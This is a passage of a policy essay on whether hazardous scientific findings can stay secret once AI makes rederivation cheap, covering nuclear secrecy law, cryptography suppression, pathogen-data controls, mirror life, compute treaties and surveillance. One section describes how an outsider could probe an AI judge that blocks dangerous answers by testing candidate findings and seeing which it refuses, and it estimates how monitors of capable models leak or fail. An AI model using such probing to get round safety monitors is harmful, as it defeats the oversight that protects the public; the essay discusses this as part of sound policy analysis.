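Blocking each extra route harms more peaceful research than blocking the one before. The holder could block the first two routes by withholding only A, but this would harm 40 projects instead of 15. Results that many routes share are often useful to many other people too.

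Withholding some of the science while leaving a route open only delays rederivation. If the price of reasoning falls 13-fold a year, withholding B alone delays an outsider with $100,000 by ln(3) / ln(13) years, or about five months. Withholding both B and C delays the same outsider by about 11 months.

Even the last row of the table may be too optimistic. If outsiders can derive B, C or D from what is already public, withholding it only means they have to derive it first. The holder may also have missed a fourth route, in which case 30 projects are harmed and outsiders can still reach the finding.

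Such routes are hard to spot in advance. Lewis and colleagues describe Australian researchers who were looking for a way to control mouse populations and in 2001 reported an altered mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. The paper caused alarm because mousepox is related to smallpox. A censor looking for weapons research might easily have overlooked a project on pest control. Another group at the same institution thought the result had been predictable, and if so, suppressing the paper would have provided less protection than it seemed to.

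Several laboratories may also be close to the same prerequisite, and each can argue that staying silent is pointless because another will soon publish. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) want researchers to ignore this argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is a good answer to a laboratory that uses its rivals as an excuse, but it won't stop a laboratory that sincerely thinks publication is safe.

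Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are able to apply a result but not to discover it. AI probably moves some beginners into this zone by helping them apply results they could not have used before, and moves skilled groups out of it by helping them derive the results themselves.

### Secret from birth

The US Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", is the best-known law that restricts knowledge no matter who produces it. When Congress passed the first version in 1946, it kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information and named the protected information "Restricted Data", according to *Security Classification of Information*. Under the 1954 version, anyone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison, and the attorney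 general can ask a court to stop someone who is about to do so.

The law covers some prerequisites as well as weapon designs. The newsletter Secrecy News reports that officials have used the law at least twice to classify privately generated information. Both cases involved ways of separating isotopes, which is how countries enrich uranium.

But the law left the basic physics in print, and the Livermore recruits needed less than three years to get from that physics to a design. So it didn't stop people from designing a fission bomb on paper. It may have done more to protect methods of producing fissile material, though the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from that of the enormous cost.

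Zhang and Henderson think the doctrine could apply to AI. If a model gave a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon, those instructions might be Restricted Data even if the model had worked everything out from public sources. The weights of an open-weight model might be born secret if users could extract such information from them. With a closed model, whose operator can filter its output, perhaps only the output would be born secret. A company's public warnings about nuclear risks could help the government show that the company had reason to expect harm.

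This is one interpretation of an old law, and its main precedent, the *Progressive* case, does not bind other courts. In practice, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, on a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) reports that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in testing. It can screen only the conversations that pass through Anthropic's systems.

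Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people will have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments may do better to focus on later steps. John Aristotle Phillips, who designed a bomb on paper as a student in 1976, wanted to make a similar point, that the government should guard plutonium more carefully.

### Holding back a whole field

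In *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, Bellovin recalls that in the 1960s and 1970s the NSA tried to suppress civilian research on cryptography, including at universities, as well as knowledge of its own work. When the agency called for a dialogue, the American Council on Education formed a study group, which recommended that researchers voluntarily submit their papers to the agency. The agency could ask them not to publish something, but could not order them to comply. A compulsory system would have run into constitutional problems.

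Bellovin considers the system a failure even at slowing research down. That is one expert's judgement, and we can't know how research would have gone without the system, but the graph suggests why he is probably right. Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group had published their central ideas by the late 1970s, and anyone could build on them without a laboratory, so asking some authors to withhold some papers left too many other routes to the same results.

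He also thinks the country gained from the NSA's defeat. In the 1990s, for example, criminals copied the identities of mobile phones to make anonymous calls, until cryptographic checks stopped this. Ellis, who had discovered public-key cryptography in secret, told Diffie, "You did more with it than we did". In the example above, the holder knows how many peaceful projects each secret will harm. Nobody could have known this for cryptography in 1975, so an official estimating the harm from suppression would have greatly underestimated it.

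### Grading biological data

More recent proposals would withhold data but not ideas. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with a record of use |
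| 2 | How viruses spread among animals and cross between species | Proof of identity |
| 3 | How viruses spread among people and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than known ones | Screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their programs to a secure computing centre instead of downloading the data, and the centre would check the results before releasing them. It could also refuse to release the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants.

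The proposal covers only newly created data, and Maiwald and colleagues show why existing data would be hard to restrict. Restoring what filtering had removed from even their largest protein models cost about $80 in computing, because anyone could download the missing sequences. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, who wants legitimate researchers to have access but objects to posting such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

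These levels may not block every route. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need measurements of what viruses do, because genetic sequences alone don't reveal enough. They acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses thrive, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise from less sensitive data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological security, considers it an open question whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a much broader range of data.

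Data access controls can also hinder the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this worry about the early days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. This exception seems hard to avoid, but the data would remain public after the outbreak ended. Over several decades, successive outbreaks could make public more and more of the data that the scheme is meant to withhold.

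Even outside an emergency, many people may need access. In 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier, whom Bellovin quotes, was one of the researchers asked to withhold details of their work on avian influenza. He and his colleagues listed over 100 organisations and about 1,000 experts who ought to have the details, and he expected them to leak once more than ten people knew them. The secure centres might reduce that risk, since their users would never hold a copy of the data. But the scheme is still a proposal, so there is no record of how well it works.

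### Where to stop short of mirror life

Scientists can also agree never to produce a prerequisite. Many people who worry about mirror life want this. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then cause fatal infections and spread through the environment. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create such life in the next 10 to 30 years.

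In December 2024, 38 researchers set out these dangers in the journal *Science*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”* (2025) quotes their recommendation that research "with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" and that funders refuse to fund it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the US National Science Foundation had awarded two grants in 2019, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work on designing and building mirror cells. According to Nautilus, some teams that had considered making mirror bacteria gave up the idea once they understood the risks.

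The remaining steps toward creating mirror life are unusually easy to foresee. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, one scientist said that the work does not depend on breakthroughs that might never happen, and offered to list what remains to be done. That should make it easier to choose a stopping point, but people disagree about where to stop.

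In the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of a workshop, one participant thought that creating a mirror-image ribosome, a version of the machinery that makes proteins in cells, might be a red line. Another thought significant technical hurdles might still separate such a ribosome from a living organism.

In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Ting Zhu (2025) argues against stopping so early. Mirror-image drugs can last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response, and Zhu expects a mirror ribosome to greatly speed up the search for them. Zhu's own laboratory has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 and is still years from succeeding. Zhu proposes a checkpoint for new rules when scientists first assemble a self-replicating cell from ordinary biological parts. There should still be time to act then, because a mirror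 version would be much harder to make.

Like result A in the example, the mirror ribosome is valuable for other purposes, so blocking it would mean losing those benefits. Zhu's checkpoint would let that research continue, but it is safe only if the later steps remain slow. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make a single long protein fragment, but AI and laboratory robots could make future work faster.

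Even research into the dangers of mirror life can make it easier to create. Fady, Winthrope and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* that many apparent gaps in knowledge are really technical barriers to creating it. They try to identify questions that researchers can answer without lowering those barriers.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills are available around the world. They want the United States instead to work openly with China and other scientific powers, and to commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. This restraint has to come before anyone creates a mirror organism, because knowledge of how to reproduce one is expected to spread quickly once it exists, according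 to RAND's project summary of the same title (2026).

Nobody has made mirror life, but that is weak evidence that restraint works, because few experts expected anyone to have made it by now. The abandoned projects are better evidence, since they show that researchers who accept the warning may stop. Not everyone accepts it, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers doubt that moratoriums are wise so long before anyone has shown that the technology is feasible.

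### What is left to withhold?

A published list of forbidden topics can also guide the people it is meant to stop. Lewis and colleagues give two examples of warnings that backfired. When countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and began its own programme. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one too. The five data levels would show a would-be attacker which measurements experts value most. Officials could describe the levels more vaguely, but the levels would then cover more harmless research.

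This objection matters less for mirror life, because the people who want to prevent it are trying to publicize the danger. It matters most when the target is not yet obvious and outsiders could reach it by reasoning alone. In mathematics, for instance, a list of banned problems would show outsiders where to look without depriving them of any data.

Supporters of data controls have a good reply to the objection that most science is already public, because their case depends on measurements that nobody has made yet. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a National Academies report, says that high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. A model may therefore lack much of the data it needs to predict how a new pathogen behaves, and longer reasoning can't replace missing measurements.

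How much protection withholding data gives depends on who lacks it. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely answers, withholding the dataset that rules out all but 30 makes a well-equipped government do five more experiments. Someone without a laboratory can't do any, so they have to wait for someone else to publish the data.

Bloomfield and colleagues think data are a good thing to control because AI is increasingly easy to obtain, while biological data remain relatively expensive and need expertise to produce. But they think such controls can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Suppose 20 countries could each produce a missing dataset, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of publishing it. The chance that at least one would publish it within ten years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

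## What would permanent containment require?

Even if every country agreed to withhold the same data, permanent containment would require the agreement to last indefinitely. Its success would therefore depend on both the initial chance of failure and how that chance changes over the years.

Let λ(t) be the hazard rate at time t. The chance that a finding stays contained until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt).

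The integral is the total hazard up to year T. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the formula to the survival of civilisation and points out that lasting survival is possible only if this total stays finite as T grows without limit. Keeping a secret permanently requires the same condition.

| Hazard rate | Still secret after 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
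|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.1% a year, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, falls to 1/2 of that after 10 years, 1/3 after 20, 1/4 after 30, and so on | 79% | 63% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 10 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |

In the last row, the total hazard never exceeds 0.01 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.144, so the chance that the secret lasts forever is exp(−0.144), or about 87 per cent. In the row above, the rate falls so slowly that the total grows without limit and the secret eventually fails, although it would still have a 32 per cent chance of being intact after a million years.

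The forum post *What is existential security* quotes a similar example from the philosopher Toby Ord. A constant 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per century leads to catastrophe after 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each century, civilisation has a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering one. The post adds that a constant risk can be good enough if it is extremely low and there is an end date. A 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret for 1,000 years would require a constant disclosure risk of about one in 9,500 a year.

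If nobody intervenes, the annual risk that containment fails will probably rise, because AI reasoning gets cheaper to run and the public record grows. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every five years, the secret has an even chance of getting out within 33 years. At a constant 0.1 per cent, it would last 1,000 years on average.

Hazards from different sources also add up. If leaks and rederivation each contribute 0.1 per cent a year, perfect security against leaks only halves the total. Permanent containment therefore requires continually driving the hazard from every source towards zero.

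### Controlling computing power

Deriving a finding with AI takes computing power, most of which comes from expensive, specialised chips with a concentrated supply chain. An authority that controlled these chips could limit how many actors have AI capable of the derivation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would impose such controls. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those of more than 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, an older open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

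The draft leaves existing models in use because it aims to prevent a superintelligence that nobody has built yet. This is a serious gap for containment, because if an existing model can derive the finding, an outsider only has to run it. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, authorities must also control its use, which takes more invasive measures. Some open-weight models already run on a consumer graphics card, so for many findings authorities would have to control computers in people's homes.

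Limits on training also weaken with time. The number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would fall below the ban's threshold after about 4.2 years and below the monitored range after about 8.4. Single inventions can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on better training methods. They expect this ban to be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, but that small number will help enforcement less once AI systems can do such research themselves.

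Inspectors would have to find hidden computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using infrared satellite images, suppliers' records, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms, which nuclear inspectors already carry out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could rerun part of a data centre's declared work to check that it happened as stated. It also warns that progress in distributed training may let people combine many small groups of chips for one large run, which would make it unsafe to exempt small sites.

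Permanent containment would require far tighter chip controls than exist today. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for about 28,000 groups of 16. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Tavenner interviewed, recommends checking each chip's location by timing signals between it and trusted servers. He thinks this would expose some smuggling and make the rest more expensive, but says that preventing it completely is impossible.

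The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require such checks. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", though a congressman says the company privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The requirements are also modest, since inspections are only one of several options in the bill, which calls them "periodic" (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move the chips first.

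Diplomacy has not gone much further. Two agreements between the United States and China address AI, but neither limits anyone's computing power. In September 2026 the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They will exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

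Even a perfect freeze on AI might not make containment permanent. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard depends on the level of technology, so if technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. A freeze on AI would similarly hold a secret's hazard rate steady, so containment would be permanent only if the freeze came before any human or machine had a real chance of deriving the finding.

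### Monitoring every capable model

Instead of limiting computing power, governments could require everyone with a capable model to restrict or monitor its use. Many actors would then have powerful AI, but none could use it to derive the finding unobserved. The rule would have to cover companies' customers, their own researchers, and intelligence agencies, which have strong reasons to look for dangerous findings and would probably ask for exemptions. Open-weight models would be the hardest to cover.

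Monitoring would have to stop almost every attempt. Suppose that 10,000 people a year try to rederive a finding, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success if nobody stops them. If monitors stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts, the chance that someone succeeds is about 1 per cent a year, which gives the secret a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If falling costs then bring in ten times as many people, monitors must stop 99.99 per cent of attempts to keep the annual risk at 1 per cent. The risk falls only if the share of attempts that monitors miss shrinks faster than the number of attempts grows.

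As training and running AI models takes less computing power, computers that were once too weak to matter would need monitoring too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they want to stop the research that would make such monitoring necessary.

### How can a monitor recognise a secret?

Like a single company's filters, these monitors would need a description of what to detect, so a person or system would have to hold the secret in some form unless the monitors blocked a whole field.

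Cryptography offers a partial solution. Nielsen mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, as a way to screen DNA orders. A company could compare an order with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences without learning what is on the list. He also mentions physical zero-knowledge proofs for nuclear inspections. An inspector could use one to confirm that a warhead is real, for instance, without learning its design.

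These methods work because a DNA sequence or a warhead has a definite form that a machine can compare with another. A derivation can use different notation or take an unexpected route, and its most important step may look like ordinary algebra. An AI judge might still recognise the finding, but it would have to contain the finding to do so, and every copy of the judge could then leak it. If 1,000 data centres each had a copy, and each copy had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the finding in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent a year. A single central judge would avoid the risk from multiple copies, but everyone would have to send it their AI systems' work.

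An outsider could use a judge that blocks dangerous answers to confirm guesses, by testing candidate findings and seeing which ones it refused. Michael DeBono tested guesses at a paper's title against its hash in much the same way. The judge could raise a silent alarm instead of refusing, but the outsider's associates would learn much the same thing from the arrest that followed. The holders could also have the judge refuse many harmless results as decoys, which would hide the real target better, but more research would be lost.

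The holders could end the risk of leaks by destroying every copy of the finding. But then no monitor could recognise it, and the next person to reach it might publish before anyone noticed the danger. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result in *Science*, and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it for mass destruction. To prevent this permanently, some group of people or machines would always have to know the secret, and each new generation of guardians could leak it.

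### Controlling what people need to use it

Controls on materials and equipment avoid much of this difficulty. For example, guards at a uranium store don't need to know how to design a bomb. Such controls challenge the premise that knowing a finding is enough to use it. They have to cover every necessary ingredient, its substitutes, and the equipment for making it.

Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already everywhere. In Bostrom's thought experiment about an easy nuclear weapon, the ingredients are glass, metal and batteries, which no government could take out of circulation. Controls can also fail if someone finds an easier way to make a scarce ingredient. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000, so the price of energy would not keep such weapons scarce. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching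 uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bomb material.

Biology has no single scarce ingredient to guard. Bostrom suggests tracking key materials and equipment, requiring suppliers to know their customers, and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. Since the 2001 anthrax attacks, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess the people with access to those pathogens. But no worldwide system coordinates such rules, so a person whom one country would reject can look for another with laxer rules.

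Personnel checks work best when a technique is new and only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Bostrom expects these checks to gain perhaps a few years before the technique becomes easy enough for others to use. The hazard rises as the technique spreads, which is the opposite of what permanent containment requires.

### Watching everyone

If the ingredients are everywhere and the finding is public, the remaining option is to stop people as they prepare to use it. Bostrom describes how this could work in a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of global economic output.

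The system would have to cover every country. Bostrom considers it unacceptable for even one state to opt out when a single person could use a weapon to kill billions. He would therefore combine the surveillance with a global authority strong enough to compel reluctant governments. He thinks together they would stabilise most vulnerabilities, but does not judge whether the benefit would outweigh the harm.

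Some critics doubt that the danger would justify such measures. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance (Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*).

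Surveillance on this scale brings back the recognition problem. The officers or their software would need a description of what preparations look like, so many thousands of people or machines would hold clues to the finding. The system would also need to watch its own staff, who would have the clues and know how to avoid being caught.

Nobody could build such a surveillance system quickly in an emergency. Bostrom thinks there might be only hours or days of warning, while the system would take years to build and treaties can take decades. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved over $10 trillion, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. One answer is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later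 government could switch it on.

The objections to surveillance apply even if the people in charge mean well. Bostrom accepts that people who think everything they say is recorded may become more conventional, and that an intolerant majority could use the system against anyone who lives differently. The system could also protect a despotic government from rebellion. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before it can operate, and showing each of them only what they need. Nielsen similarly wants technical limits that don't depend on trusting whoever is in charge. He thinks surveillance could be much improved, because governments have usually designed it with little outside oversight. But he says nobody yet knows how to build a system that meets his standard.

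Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty, too, could help an authoritarian government. They consider this a smaller danger than letting the AI race continue, which could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. But they argue for restrictions that end once AI development is safe enough, so their argument is much harder to use in defence of an authority that has to guard a secret for ever.

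Such an authority would also have to last as long as the secret had to be kept. With a 0.5 per cent chance each year of collapsing or giving up the task, it would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Advanced AI might make it far more durable. Software doesn't age, and many copies could check one another against their original instructions, so the yearly chance of failure for an authority run by AI could perhaps fall quickly enough for it to last permanently.

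But the same durability would preserve the authority's mistakes. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. It could also make scientific mistakes permanent. If such an authority had banned public-key cryptography in 1975, people would have had no evidence of what they were missing. Bostrom regards a complete halt to invention as itself an existential catastrophe.

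### Using the time to build a defence

Containment doesn't have to be permanent if a defence makes the finding harmless before an outsider rederives it. One success is then no longer enough, because the outsider can't do much damage with the finding. The switch to post-quantum cryptography is an example. Such a defence has to reach nearly everyone who is exposed before containment fails.

Suppose the defence has a constant chance μ of being ready in any given year, and the secret has a constant hazard rate λ. The chance that the defence comes first is

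μ / (μ + λ).

If the defence takes ten years on average (μ = 10 per cent) and the hazard is 2 per cent a year, the chance that the defence is ready before the secret gets out is 83 per cent. Either halving the hazard or doubling the speed of work on the defence raises it to 91 per cent. A secret can therefore be well worth keeping even if it won't last for ever. The powers needed to keep it can also have an end date, although a government may be reluctant to give them up.

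Nielsen compares this approach to fire safety. People build with safer materials, install alarms and enforce fire codes rather than trying to design matches that can't burn down a house. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He suggests that societies could protect buildings against airborne disease similarly. High-containment laboratory space costs about $1,000 per square foot, no more than a few times the price of property in San Francisco. Nielsen thinks this comparison shows that securing ordinary buildings might be affordable if biological disasters became common or severe enough.

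General defences like these don't require anyone to reveal the secret. Cleaner air helps against many pathogens, including ones unknown to the people who build the systems that clean it. A vaccine or software patch is usually aimed at a particular threat, so its developers need to know something about that threat, and testing and distributing it involves more people. The holders of the secret then have to choose between keeping the authorised group small and getting a defence quickly. The withheld botulinum sequence shows how badly keeping the group small can go.

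The market won't necessarily provide the general defences. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers suffer quickly and visibly from poor safety, as in aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. They supply it badly when the harm is slow or falls on other people, so governments would probably have to pay. In another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, societies become willing to spend more on safety as they get richer, and the hazard rate can eventually fall fast enough for lasting survival. This is some reason for optimism, but the model assumes that policymakers respond sensibly to the risk and that spending can reduce it.

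For some findings, spending might achieve very little. Scher and colleagues expect at least one future technology to be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Nielsen calls the worst cases "dominant recipes for ruin", which would be extremely difficult to defend against whatever other technologies people had. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. Probably the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. In such a case μ is zero, and secrecy can only gain time. Bostrom thinks many people would still value that time, because they would rather an unavoidable disaster came after they and the people they love had died.
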